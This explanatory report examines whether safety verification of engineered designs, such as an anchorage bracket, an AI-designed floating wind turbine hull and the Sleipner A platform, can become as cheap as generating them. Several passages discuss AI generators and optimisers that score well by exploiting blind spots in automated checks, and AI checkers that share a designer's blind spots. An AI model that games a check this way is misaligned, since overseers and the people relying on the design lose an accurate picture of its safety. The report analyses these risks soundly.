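# Whether verifying the safety of engineered designs can become as cheap as generating them

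## The two costs and how to compare them

Engineering design requires both generation and verification. *Generation* is producing a candidate design in enough detail for somebody to check it. *Verification* is confirming, by any mix of calculation, proof, test and review, that the design meets stated safety requirements. Optimisation software and AI systems have made generation very cheap for some kinds of part. Whether verification can become as cheap depends a good deal on what one counts as its cost.

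A steel bracket bolted to the top of a building can hold a ring from which a window cleaner hangs. Software can draw such a bracket in minutes. For harder structures, such as parts for scientific instruments, Ryan McClelland of NASA says design can take as little as an hour or two. Dezeen's *NASA uses AI to design hardware* reports 30 to 40 successive versions in a few hours, each tested by finite-element analysis, which computes stresses and movements by dividing a structure into many small pieces. Slides from NASA (2023) put the older process at months to years and the new one at hours to days, though a finished part must still pass inspection and qualification before flight.

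Before anyone hangs from the bracket, an engineer has to know rather more than its shape:

- how hard the rope can pull, and from which directions, when a person falls a metre before it goes tight;
- whether two people might clip on to a ring meant for one;
- how strong this batch of steel is, and the bolts, and the concrete behind them;
- what fifteen winters of salt and small repeated loads will do to the thinnest section;
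- whether an installer can fit it upside down;
- whether the computer model resembles the bracket that came out of the workshop;
- whether anyone besides the designer has looked, and who pays if they were all wrong.

Almost none of this is in the drawing.

### What verification consists of

A *specification* states in writing what the design must do and must never do, and under which conditions. A *hazard* is a condition of the system or its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as salt water behind the mounting plate or the second window cleaner. *Validation* means checking that a model or a set of requirements matches the real world. If the specification leaves out the second window cleaner, the bracket can meet it and still kill someone, which is a failure of validation even though verification succeeded. Usage varies between fields. NASA describes its stress-analysis programs as validation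 software, though this report calls checking a part against its requirements verification. A *false acceptance* happens when a check passes an unsafe design.

The cost of verification has five parts, and they behave differently enough that it pays to keep them apart:

1. Finding the hazards and writing the specification. Somebody has to think of the second window cleaner.
2. Computing or proving that the design meets the specification. For the bracket this is mostly finite-element analysis. For software or a chip it may be a formal proof, a mathematical argument that a computer checks step by step.
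3. Validating the model by physical test, which means making the bracket, pulling on it and comparing the result with the prediction.
4. Independent review, in which people or tools that did not produce the design examine it and its evidence, and certification, the formal acceptance of the design by a regulator or an authorised body.
5. The expected loss from false acceptance. Nobody sends an invoice for this until the bracket fails, but a cheap check that lets more unsafe designs through has moved its cost here.

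US workplace rules cover this kind of bracket as an anchorage, which OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, defines as a secure point of attachment for lifelines and similar equipment. In a letter about testing, OSHA (2019) accepts a pull of 2,500 pounds on an anchorage with a design load of 1,250 pounds and an ultimate strength of 5,000. The test therefore reaches half the strength that the engineer claims. A pull to the full 5,000 pounds might ruin the bracket. Above 2,500 pounds, the claim depends on calculation, and on somebody having checked that the calculation suits this bracket and this wall.

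### One more design, or the system that checks it

"The cost of checking" can mean the cost of checking one more design or the cost of building the means to check any design at all. The test rig, the library of material data, the validated computer model and the specification may each take years to produce, but once they exist, checking another bracket design costs little. If a company spent a hypothetical $2 million on such a system, that would come to $200,000 per design for ten bracket designs and $200 per design for ten thousand.

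The saving lasts only while new designs resemble the ones the company built the system for. A model validated on thick milled plates may be wrong about thin printed struts, in which case the company has to spend part of the $2 million again. This matters especially for AI-generated designs, because much of their appeal is in shapes nobody has made before.

Screening is a fast, approximate form of verification that discards weak candidates before slower checks begin. In each round of *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), a language model proposes up to three versions of a part, such as a stent, the small mesh tube that holds an artery open. Programs first run checks that take almost no time, for example whether a version follows the design rules and whether its geometry builds, before running a slower simulation.

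### A formula for the total

With the fixed cost set aside, the cost of arriving at one accepted design is roughly

C = n(g + s) + F/p + qL

Here n is the number of candidates, each of which costs g to generate and s to screen. Each full review of a submitted design costs F, including any calculation, testing and certification the design needs. A submission passes with probability p. An accepted design is unsafe with probability q, in which case the loss is L.

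Dividing by p accounts for repeated attempts. If submissions are independent, the chance that the first pass comes on attempt k is (1 − p)^(k−1) × p, so the average number of attempts is 1/p. If p is one half, a team pays for two reviews on average.

As an invented example, let n = 1,000, g = $5, s = $1, F = $200,000 and p = 0.5. Generation and screening cost $6,000 and the reviews cost $400,000, for a total of $406,000, excluding qL. If generation and screening became free, the team would save about 1.5%. The table compares this with other possible changes.

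| Change (invented figures) | Generation and screening | Reviews | Total without qL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6,000 | $400,000 | $406,000 |
| Generation and screening free | $0 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Screening at $50 a candidate, raising p to 0.8 | $55,000 | $250,000 | $305,000 |
| Full review at half the price | $6,000 | $200,000 | $206,000 |

Spending fifty times as much on screening saves money overall if it raises the pass rate that far. A team that can afford a thousand attempts can submit a better design, and this is probably the main way cheap generation can lower the cost of verification. McClelland makes a similar claim about NASA's parts, saying that after stress analysis the process "actually lowers risk".

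The assumption of independence is questionable. A failed review usually produces a list of faults, and a team that fixes them will do better the next time, so F/p overstates the cost. F/p can also badly understate it. Suppose a team is equally likely to have a generator whose designs pass nine times in ten or one whose designs pass once in ten. The average pass rate is still 0.5, but the average number of reviews is about 5.6 instead of 2, because the bad generator repeats the same kind of mistake.

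The term qL can be trivial or far larger than all the others. If L is $20 million, a q of 1 in 10,000 adds $2,000 and a q of 1 in 100 adds $200,000. q depends on the share of submissions that are unsafe as well as on how strict the review is. If a review passes every safe design and 1 in 100 unsafe designs, and half the submissions are unsafe, about 1 in 100 accepted designs is unsafe. If only 1 in 20 submissions is unsafe, that figure drops to about 1 in 1,900, and the pass rate rises to 95%. A generator that produces safer designs therefore lowers two terms of the formula.

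A generator that has merely become good at passing the check does the opposite. Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 has a flaw that the screening cannot detect and that improves its score, such as a wall that makes the bracket lighter but is too thin to survive corrosion. A search through 1,000 candidates has about a 63% chance of including at least one of these, and since the search picks the best score, it will tend to pick that one. McClelland warns that the algorithm, left to itself, sometimes makes structures too thin. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) gives a related warning about scoring a generated part by how much its shape overlaps with a reference shape. A part can score high and still have a bolt pattern that is off by a millimetre, or a member that buckles at a quarter of its rated load. The paper replaces this score with simulated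 loads and explicit thresholds, including a buckling load at least 1.5 times the applied one. That removes this blind spot but does not help with hazards for which nobody wrote a threshold.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

For many problems, checking an answer takes far less work than finding one. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives a more extreme example, in which two 1,000-digit prime numbers are multiplied together. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but a computer can confirm a proposed answer in a split second. Mathematical proofs are also much easier to check than to find when the author writes out every step, because a reader or a proof checker (a small program that accepts or rejects each step) only has to follow them.

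In each of these cases, the answer contains everything needed to check it, which is usually not true of a safety claim. One successful demonstration is enough to show that a bracket can hold a person. But the claim that it will not drop a person under any permitted condition covers every load direction, temperature, installer and year of service in the specification, and a single counterexample refutes it. Even a thousand successful pulls don't prove this claim, especially when the failure in question is rare.

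The asymmetry does return when the goal is to show that a design is *unsafe*. Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding bugs in a large body of code but can much more easily judge whether a suspected bug is real once a language model points to it. An engineer could use AI critics on the bracket in the same way, and every confirmed fault would be useful to know about. But a critic's failure to find more faults does not show that the bracket has none, which is what the window cleaner cares about.

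Physics can reduce the number of cases an engineer has to check. In a bracket that stays within its elastic range, stress grows in proportion to load, so checking the heaviest permitted pull from a given direction also covers every lighter pull from that direction. A few worst cases can therefore cover an infinite range of loads. This fails when the worst case lies inside the range rather than at its limits. For example, a light load that repeats at the bracket's natural frequency can stress it more than a heavy, steady load. Someone with engineering knowledge has to determine which situation applies.

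### Designing for the check

A designer can also choose a design that is easy to check. Many websites, for example, let users write in a simple markup language instead of full HTML because it is hard to confirm that a given piece of HTML is harmless, even when it is. Similarly, an engineer designing a bracket can choose a thick, plain shape with one obvious path for the load.

Anchorage rules offer both routes. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Fall Protection Anchorage Design Insights*, an anchorage must either be able to hold 5,000 pounds for each person attached, or be designed, installed and used under a qualified person's supervision as part of a complete system with a safety factor of at least two. The flat figure is easy to apply, and an article in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2018) suggests that this may be why so many people believe it is the only rule. Inspectors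 who apply it mechanically reject sound anchor points, sometimes in places where fall protection is already difficult.

Restricting designs makes them easier to verify, but it adds weight, uses more material or rejects some designs that were fine. McClelland's structures weigh up to two-thirds less than conventional parts. A designer who used some of that saving to make the parts thicker would lose some performance but might get a much simpler argument for safety. This trade-off is easier to explore when designs are easy to generate, since a team can ask for a hundred designs that all obey a restrictive rule and keep the lightest.

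The designer can also hand over evidence that makes the design easier to check. For example, suppose someone multiplies two large primes. A stranger who receives only the result will struggle to confirm that it is the product of two primes, but can do so quickly if given the primes as well. The difficulty of checking therefore depends partly on what the designer has to deliver, and a customer or regulator can set that requirement.

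### Three positions on where the costs are heading

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, takes an optimistic view in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He proposes a "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely matches the solution's real quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of only passed or failed. He expects AI to solve any solvable task with all five properties within a few years. He adds that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or good test cases beforehand, which is the fixed cost described above.

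The bracket's weight and its computed stress have all five properties. Its safety over fifteen years on a seaside roof lacks at least two, because the check takes years and a short test is a poor guide to the outcome. Wei recognises such cases and gives the example of a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to evaluate. He also writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a site like Instagram is working properly, which seems right for whether photos load but wrong for whether strangers can read private messages. Checking safety is more like checking the privacy of the messages. On this reading, the law predicts rapid progress on whatever engineers can check automatically, but gives little indication of whether they have chosen the right things to check.

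John Wentworth (2022), in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, disputes the intuition that verification is easier than generation. He thinks people get it from a class of problems that computer scientists call NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Verification is almost certainly easier than generation within that class, but this is close to circular because the class is defined by easy verification. His counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it stops.

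A good objection in the replies to his post is that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. A customer who can't easily tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for one without loops. Wentworth answers that rejecting borderline cases works poorly against a designer who is, in effect, searching for something that will fool the checker. Both points seem right for brackets. Regulators can and do refuse designs whose safety is hard to establish. But a search through thousands of candidates for the best score is also a search for errors in the scoring method, even if the designer doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

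In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that his deeper disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano is over whether verification is *easy*, which is a stronger claim than that it is easier than generation. The distinction matters once software generates the designs, because people originally compared verification with the effort of a human designer. In the invented example above, one full review costs 40,000 times as much as generating one candidate, and that could be true even if reviewing a bracket takes less effort than designing one by hand.

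Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn the imbalance into an economic model (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Every task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and a cost to verify, which they write as

c_H = w × t / S

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time reality takes to reveal an error, and S is the expert's stock of experience. A firm can safely hand over a task only if automating it costs less than the human wage and verifying it costs less than the firm's budget for verification. Tasks that are cheap to automate and too expensive to verify fall into what the authors call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where firms have reason to go ahead anyway. Experience also wears away in the model, because junior staff lose the routine work through which they would have learned to check. For the bracket, t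 is close to nothing for an arithmetic slip and many years for corrosion, which matches the pattern of what is cheap to check and what is not.

The model is theoretical and has not been calibrated to data. Its authors describe it as reduced-form, take the wage, the budget and the growth of computing power as given, and plot their curves from illustrative values. They cite studies of employment and software that make the story plausible but don't estimate either cost curve. A press release from MIT Sloan, *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), says that Catalini "found" that biology fixes the time a human needs for checking, but this is an assumption of the model.

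Part of the result also follows from the definitions. When a check becomes measurable, as when a program passes an automated test, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as execution, so "verification" covers only the checks that still need a person. Finite-element analysis of a bracket would count as execution. These definitions are reasonable, but they mean that the scarcity of human checking in the model does not show that checking as a whole stays expensive. That depends on how much of F engineers can move into s, which has to be assessed for each industry.

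Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that the automatic checking mathematicians and programmers already use will spread to other knowledge work, with documents carrying a checklist of properties that several language models have confirmed. Catalini and colleagues regard AI checking AI as a trap because the designer and the checker will share blind spots. They represent this as a penalty, whose size they assume to be much larger than one. That size matters a great deal. If two checks each miss 1 unsafe design in 100 and err independently, 1 in 10,000 gets past both. If they miss the same designs, 1 in 100 still gets through, and the second check increases confidence without catching any more unsafe designs.

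Their treatment of liability can be expressed in the formula. A firm that bears only part of the damage will count only part of qL. Suppose (again with invented figures) that the firm can halve the $200,000 cost of a review, but doing so raises q from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and that L is $50 million. With a pass rate of one half, the cheaper review saves $200,000 for each design that passes but adds $450,000 of expected loss, so it is a net loss for everyone taken together. If the firm would pay only a fifth of the damages, its share of the added loss is $90,000, and it gains by choosing the cheaper review.

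## A floating wind turbine foundation designed by AI

A wind turbine in deep water stands on a floating hull held in place by mooring lines. The hull has to keep a tower more than a hundred metres tall nearly upright through decades of wind and waves, using as little steel as possible. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called The AI Engineer that designed such a hull for a 20-megawatt turbine. The team, mostly at Zhejiang University, sent the design to the China Classification Society (CCS). Classification societies write technical rules for ships and offshore structures and check designs against them. CCS gave the hull an early-stage approval.

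The paper also makes the larger claim that a score the system calculates in minutes is a "faithful predictor of professional regulatory judgment". If so, engineers could move a good part of the expensive review (F in the formula above) into the cheap screening (s).

### From written requirements to a hull

A language model coordinates the work, while conventional engineering programs do the structural calculations. The model first turns written requirements into a structured specification covering the owner's wishes, the site's sea conditions and the relevant clauses of the classification rules. The authors report no test of whether this step loses any information.

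The program then uses topology optimisation to work out roughly where the material should go. It starts with the layout of a standard research platform and divides the available space into small elements. Finite-element analysis calculates the stress in each element under load. The program deletes elements that carry little, puts some back where stress is high, and repeats this until the result hardly changes. It searches for the stiffest layout with a fixed volume of material by minimising ½UᵀKU, where U lists the displacements of the structure and K describes its stiffness.

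The system scales this layout to fit the turbine. It keeps the vertical dimensions and multiplies the horizontal ones by the square root of the ratio of the new power rating to the old, so going from 5 to 20 megawatts would double the radius and spacing of the columns. It then adjusts this factor to use the least steel per megawatt while keeping the hull's tilt within 5° under the strongest rated thrust on the rotor.

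A method called particle swarm optimisation chooses the diameters and wall thicknesses. Each "particle" is a candidate set of dimensions. In every round it moves partly towards the best set it has found so far and partly towards the best that any particle has found. The swarm looks for the lightest hull within these limits:

- In operation, the hull tilts by no more than 5° on average and 10° at most.
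- No member carries more than its permitted load.
- The natural frequency of the structure stays away from the rate at which the rotor turns and the rate at which its three blades pass the tower.
- Over 25 years, the critical welds use up no more than a third of their calculated fatigue life.

A full finite-element analysis of every particle would take too long, so the system calculates the hull's response to unit loads once and uses the result to work out the effect of changed dimensions. A slower program, Zwind, simulates the turbine, hull, moorings and control system moving together in ordinary and extreme conditions.

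When a check fails, the system chooses from a fixed list of corrections and runs the phase again. For example, it rebuilds a damaged mesh or changes the dimensions of an overstressed member. If it cannot satisfy all the limits at once, it goes back to an earlier layout. If a solver stops without an answer, the system can apply the load in smaller steps or loosen the solver's tolerance. An engineer should probably review every case of loosened tolerance, because the solver can then return an inaccurate answer instead of visibly failing. The system logs its actions, so the engineer could find these cases.

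The solvers produce the same results from the same inputs, but the language model may make different decisions on another run. Yu and colleagues, whose main figures come from single runs, list this as a limitation and recommend that anyone preparing a regulatory submission repeat the whole search with different random seeds.

### How the Automated Reviewer scores a design

A module called the Automated Reviewer gives each candidate between 0 and 100 points on five dimensions and takes a weighted average.

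| Dimension | Weight | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the turbine | 0.15 | Economy |
| Steel per megawatt | 0.30 | Economy |
| Cost per kilowatt | 0.25 | Economy |
| Constructability | 0.15 | Economy, and indirectly safety |
| Fatigue life | 0.15 | Safety |

The search ends when a candidate meets all the simulated limits and averages at least 85, with no dimension below 60. The scoring was calibrated on 11 real floating wind projects of 2 to 20 megawatts. Connecting the software and calibrating the score took about three person-months.

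Scoring takes 2 to 5 minutes per candidate and needs no new simulation, because it uses numbers from earlier steps, which also take time. A credible fatigue life has to come from a load simulation or an approximation of one, and Yu and colleagues say that simulating one iteration of a floating turbine design often takes hours or even days on a computing cluster. The 2 to 5 minutes cover only the last step of screening, so the total, s, is larger.

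Oddly, the weights can rank a hull with a low fatigue score above a heavy, cautious one. A hull with 60 points for fatigue and 100 for everything else averages 94, more than the design the team sent to CCS scored. A heavy, cautious hull with 60 points each for steel and cost and 100 for everything else averages 78 and fails. Every candidate in this project was for a 20-megawatt turbine, so capacity presumably added the same points to each.

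The system rejects any hull that breaks a simulated limit on strength, tilt or fatigue, however high its score. The simulations therefore provide most of the safety screening, and the score mainly picks the cheapest of the hulls that pass.

### The comparison with TuQiang

The paper compares the AI-designed hull with TuQiang, a 20-megawatt floating turbine that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years. The AI design needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, against 278 for TuQiang, and costs 18,197 yuan per kilowatt, against 19,800. Both figures are 8.1% lower, a difference of 450 tonnes of steel and about 32 million yuan for the whole turbine.

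The savings in steel and cost are probably a single saving. Multiplying TuQiang's cost by the ratio of the two steel figures gives 18,197 yuan, which matches the reported cost to the yuan, so the cost seems to have been calculated from the steel figures instead of estimated separately. If the system prices all its candidates this way, 55% of the score depends on steel use alone. Steel is also an incomplete guide to cost here, because TuQiang's hull combines steel with concrete to use less steel, according to Seetao's *The world's largest single floating wind turbine empirical project has been launched* (2026).

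It would be a mistake to compare three person-months with two years of work by 200 people, because the AI system started from a problem that other people had already spent those two years working out. TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation are both authors of the paper. The engineer supplied design information, representatives of the owner supplied site data, and TuQiang is one of the 11 projects the scoring is based on. It is therefore hard to say how much human effort the system would save on a project that started from nothing, though this isn't a criticism of the hull.

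TuQiang is also much further along. Seetao reports that TuQiang's designers ran many scale-model tests, began construction in May 2026, and plan to finish it by the end of the year and then operate it at sea for at least six months. Waves at the site reach up to 23 metres once in 50 years. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that human designs keep improving and that they would need to repeat the comparison from time to time.

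### What the China Classification Society approved

The team submitted only its highest-scoring candidate, which had 91 points. The file included drawings and calculations of strength, motion, moorings and stability, for both intact and damaged hulls. A panel of CCS experts asked three rounds of questions, first about the design rationale and the hull's static behaviour, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and extreme conditions. The team replied with further analyses and revised the design. CCS then issued an Approval in Principle.

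So the hull CCS approved was not exactly the one that had scored 91, and the paper doesn't say how much they differ. It does report that the system's logs let its authors trace each question to the calculation that had prompted it, which substantially sped up their answers. This could reduce F, though the paper gives no times.

An Approval in Principle applies to a concept. DNV, another classification society, describes it as confirming that a design is feasible and faces no significant technical obstacles. *Approval in Principle and Novel Concept Classification* (2023), from the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), describes it as a statement that the concept complies with the *intent* of the most applicable rules, subject to conditions. A road map lists what the client still has to do and submit before final approval.

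The French society Bureau Veritas publishes a list of documents for each stage, which gives some idea of the gap between them. *Your Partner for Innovative & Novel Design* lists partial structural drawings and preliminary analyses of extreme loads only for the upper of the society's two levels of Approval in Principle. The next stage, the basic design assessment, adds material specifications, installation and inspection manuals, and methods for analysing fatigue and accidents. The Zhejiang team's file already covered fatigue and hull damage, so it went beyond the minimum for Approval in Principle in some respects.

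For an example of what comes next, the manufacturer Dongfang Electric received an Approval in Principle from CCS for a 17-megawatt floating hull in September 2024. The detailed design passed around the start of August 2026, nearly two years later. Xinhua's *东方电气17兆瓦漂浮式风电浮体设计通过权威认证* (2026), an article supplied by the company's own research institute, says that CCS's second review covered the power cable, the mechanical and electrical equipment, fire protection and lifesaving as well as the structure and moorings. Between the two approvals, the designers optimised the design several times, simulated fatigue at the most heavily loaded points and tested the hull in a basin with wind, waves and current. Much of this was design work, so the two years don't measure F alone. Even so, an AI system that drew the original concept in an afternoon would have shortened the project very little.

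The AI-designed hull has not yet gone through any of that. Yu and colleagues say that Zwind cannot resolve breaking waves, the slam of water against the hull or strongly nonlinear drag. Those need either physical tests in a wave basin, which the AI system cannot organise, or fluid simulations that take too much computation to be practical. Renew Economy's *Australian researchers say new floating turbine design could cut costs* describes a basin test in Shanghai that used a model about 2 metres tall, for a hull meant to carry a turbine of up to 3.6 megawatts. Yu and colleagues also want a full-scale prototype to support any claim that the AI-designed hull can survive a typhoon.

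The system also handles fabrication only approximately, because it takes the constraints from its prompt rather than from an exact manufacturing model. It does not produce weld maps, a weld inspection schedule or a plan for lifting the hull in the yard. People have to do the detailed design, inspect the fabrication and obtain final approval.

### Whether the score predicts approval

Suppose a share p of the designs with such a high score would pass CCS's review. If p were only 5%, a single submission would still pass one time in twenty, so one pass rules out only values of p below 5%, at 95% one-sided confidence. Five passes out of five would rule out values below 55%. The team would need 29 passes in a row to support a pass rate of at least 90%.

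The true pass rate is probably well above 5%, because experienced engineers prepared the file and the procedure lets applicants revise a design until the reviewers are satisfied. CCS has given the same approval to concepts that people designed in the usual way, including a floating turbine foundation with a built-in fish farm (OE Digital, *Approval granted for floating wind platform that includes fish farm*). Bureau Veritas says it reviews more than 80 applications a year. Perhaps most serious concepts pass in the end, but that would make this result less informative about the score. If 95% of high-scoring designs pass and 90% of low-scoring ones do too, one pass by a high-scoring design provides almost no evidence about whether the score matters.

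A real test would need some low-scoring designs. The team could send CCS ten hulls from above the threshold and ten from below it without revealing which are which, though this would be expensive. A cheaper test would be to take old designs that reviewers had rejected or sent back for major changes, and check whether the Automated Reviewer scores them below the threshold.

The threshold is also hard to read as a prediction of regulatory approval. It was set at 85 because that is the 90th percentile among reference projects that had passed regulatory review, so about nine in ten of those approved projects would score below it and fail. The threshold may be useful for finding unusually economical hulls, but it cannot separate designs that regulators accept from those they refuse.

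A second kind of evidence comes from scoring the reference projects again, this time against published rules from DNV. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.717, where 1 would mean that both methods put the projects in the same order and 0 would mean no relationship. The scores differed by 3.9 points on average. For 89% of the projects, both scores were at least 60 and within 15 points of each other.

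It is unclear how many projects these figures cover. Ten out of 11 is 91% and nine out of 11 is 82%, so 89% of 11 projects is impossible. Eight out of nine would fit, as would 49 out of 55 if each of 11 projects had five separate scores. The correlation suggests nine projects. Without ties, nine projects can have a rank correlation of 0.717, while the nearest possible values for 11 are 0.718 and 0.709. Ties could also produce 0.717 with 11 projects, so nine is only a guess. With so few projects, the correlation is very uncertain either way. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.9 for 11 projects and 0.1 to 0.9 for nine.

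The main weakness is that the same team produced both sets of scores, and scored only projects that people had already judged good enough to pursue. A larger sample of the same kind would not fix this. The exercise shows some agreement about which of these designs are better, but estimating q, the chance that an accepted design is unsafe, requires knowing how bad designs score.

### Searching for a high score

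Like the search for a high-scoring bracket, this search tends to select designs that the score overrates. As a rough illustration, suppose the score and the regulator's judgement both follow bell curves across all candidates and have a correlation of 0.717. The best-scoring of 1,000 candidates will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average on the score, but only about 2.3 in the regulator's judgement. That is still an excellent result for a cheap check, and screening would be well worth its cost if this were the only problem.

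However, the calculation assumes that the correlation holds for any design the search finds. The correlation comes from existing projects, whose designers had reasons to leave margins. *Surrogate-Based Design Optimization of Floating Wind Turbines in Time Domain* (Yildirim, Dimitrov et al., 2025) attributes the conservative design of floating turbines to immature technology, limited operating experience and harsh seas. Some of the extra steel in a human design is there because nobody knows exactly what the sea will do. An optimiser that minimises steel will remove it wherever the calculated limits allow.

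This brings a design closer to those limits, where errors in the model become more dangerous. If real loads are 5% higher than simulated ones, a member designed to carry 80% of its permitted load will carry 84%, which is still within the limit, but one designed to carry 99% will carry 104%. This can happen without the optimiser finding a bug in the software. A slightly inaccurate model is enough, and finite-element models sometimes have larger errors.

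A larger gap could matter with slamming waves, which Zwind does not fully resolve. A search might thin the steel where a breaking wave hits hardest, because the simulation underestimates the load there. There is no evidence that this happened to the Zhejiang hull. But the Automated Reviewer could not detect such a flaw, since its fatigue score would come from the same simulation, and the thinner hull would earn more points for using less steel.

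One defence is to test only the final designs with a check that the search cannot optimise against, such as a different simulator or a basin test. The CCS panel was such a check here, at least for the objections that the team had not anticipated. The team could now turn the panel's questions into automatic checks. That would probably improve the next hull, but its approval would then be weaker evidence of safety against hazards that neither the team nor the panel had thought of.

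Another defence is to measure the fast check's error directly. *FLOAT* (Ribeiro, Pimenta and colleagues, 2026) uses software to optimise the *tower* of a floating turbine against fatigue, replacing repeated full simulations with a quick estimate. It compares this estimate with 6,468 detailed simulations and reports a mean error of −8.6%. It also reports that the redesign raised the tower's fatigue life from 9 months to 25 years. The tower is under review for inclusion in an official 22-megawatt reference design, so it has less outside approval than the Zhejiang hull, but the evidence for its screening method is considerably stronger. The average can still hide large errors for particular towers, and the detailed simulations themselves need validating by physical test.

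The company LEAP 71 designs rocket engines with software called Noyron and fires them on a test stand. According to the newsletter AI Observer, the company learned about problems during ignition from one engine test, and it has since validated a new ignition system for later tests. Firing an engine on a stand can reveal a bad start within seconds, whereas a floating hull may not meet its worst storm for years.

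### Conditions for using the method elsewhere

Yu and colleagues think their method would carry over to other offshore structures, long bridges, tall buildings and aircraft parts. They name three conditions:

1. Reliable programs can simulate the relevant physics.
2. Written standards express the requirements as numerical thresholds.
3. Enough existing designs are available to calibrate the score.

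They expect the set-up in another field to take about as long as it did here, or less, although they haven't tried it. They exclude fields where engineers rely mainly on empirical rules and fields without a standard route to certification.

The third condition is hard to reconcile with the appeal of AI-generated designs. When a shape is unfamiliar, the score is an extrapolation, and more work may be needed after the first three person-months.

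A fourth condition should probably be a record of designs that failed, in review or in service. Without one, a team can tune a score to favor designs that resemble approved ones, but cannot measure how often the score passes an unsafe design. Floating wind has barely begun to build such a record. Linghang, a 16-megawatt turbine among the 11 reference projects, was only starting to be installed at sea in April 2026, according to Guangdong Information Office's *World's largest deep-sea floating wind power platform installed in Yangjiang* (2026).

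## The Sleipner A platform and the error in its computer analysis

The concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian offshore gas platform, sank in a fjord near Stavanger on 23 August 1991, before it had a deck. The design had passed a large finite-element analysis, the contractor's quality checks and an outside review. Statoil, the state oil company that had ordered the platform, opened an inquiry with the research institute SINTEF as its technical adviser.

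### How the base sank

The base was 110 metres high and consisted of 24 hollow concrete cells, four of which continued upwards as shafts to carry the deck. To fit the deck on a platform like this, builders flood the cells until the base is almost submerged, float the deck over the top, then pump the water out so that the base rises and lifts the deck. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) explains that this takes the base about 20 metres deeper than it will sit in service, so the water pressure on it is highest before the platform has produced any gas.

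Thicker walls would resist the pressure better, but a base that is too heavy won't float or will be unstable under tow. Designers therefore use fairly low safety factors and little more concrete than they need. Sleipner's designers made the curved outer walls of its cells 490 millimetres thick instead of 500.

Where the straight inner walls met, they enclosed small triangular shafts called tricells. The tricells had openings at the top, so they filled with seawater as soon as the tops of the cells went under. The water then pushed outwards on the tricell walls with the full pressure of its depth, and in places little or no pressure on the other side opposed it.

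On the day of the accident the crew were lowering the base in a controlled test. About five metres short of the planned depth they heard a bang, and water rushed into one of the shafts faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank within 18 minutes and imploded on the way down. Wackers (2004) reports in *Resonating Cultures* that all 22 people on board survived and that seismological stations registered a tremor of magnitude 3. Collins and colleagues put the value of the structure at $180 million and the total loss at about $700 million.

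### What a 47% error does to a safety margin

The wall failed in shear, a force that pushes one slice of a material past the next. Water pushes on the whole span of a tricell wall and the corners hold it at both ends, so the shear is greatest near the corners.

The usual estimate is that the analysis underestimated this shear by 47% of its true value. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) gives the computed shear forces as 53% of the correct values, which makes the true force about 1.9 times the computed one. Wackers puts the underestimate at 43%. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a re-analysis from NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, puts it at about 45%.

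Suppose the designers gave the wall exactly 1.5 times the strength that the computed shear required. Its real margin would then be

1.5 × 0.53 ≈ 0.80

and it would fail at 80% of the load it was meant to carry. A safety factor of 1.5 can absorb an underestimate of up to a third. If the 47% had been relative to the computed value, the true force would have been 1.47 times the computed one, leaving a margin of 1.5 / 1.47 ≈ 1.02, and the wall would just have held.

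The wall had to withstand the pressure of 70 metres of water, so with a safety factor of 1.5 it should not have failed until 105 metres. The calculation above predicts failure at about 56 metres, but the wall actually failed at about 65. Some difference is to be expected because the calculation wrongly assumes that the designers knew how much shear the wall could take.

After the accident, Collins and colleagues calculated that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 metres, close to the estimated depth of the real failure. They used a more elaborate finite-element analysis with a model of how reinforced concrete behaves, based on years of laboratory tests at the University of Toronto. They already had the estimate, but they say that 62 metres came from their first run.

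A hand calculation can give the shear force, because by symmetry each end of the wall carries half the water's load. In NAFEMS's simplified geometry, the wall spans 5 metres. At a depth of 65 metres, water presses with about 65 tonnes on each square metre, so a strip of wall one metre tall takes 325 tonnes and each end carries about 162. An analysis with Sleipner's error would give about 86 tonnes.

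### Why the analysis gave the wrong force

A finite-element program first calculates how the corner points of each element move, then derives the stresses at a few points inside it. The Sleipner model divided the structure into 23,000 elements, but the engineers were modelling the whole base with late-1980s computers, which left only a few elements for each tricell wall. The shear in such a wall rises steadily from zero in the middle to a peak at each end, and a model with large elements can easily miss the peak.

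A design change made the mesh even coarser. The team found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness and filled the sharp corners with triangles of concrete, which shortened the span and added little weight. According to Wackers, the engineers thought this was a smart solution. The change also cut the number of elements along the wall from six to four, which they considered harmless.

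Some of the elements were also skewed, with angles 13° and 26° away from a right angle. In tests by NAFEMS, an undistorted rectangular element gave exactly the right average shear at its centre. With distorted elements similar to Sleipner's, the shear was about 48% wrong even at the point where the program calculated it. Using that value as the maximum shear in the wall would have given an error of about 62%.

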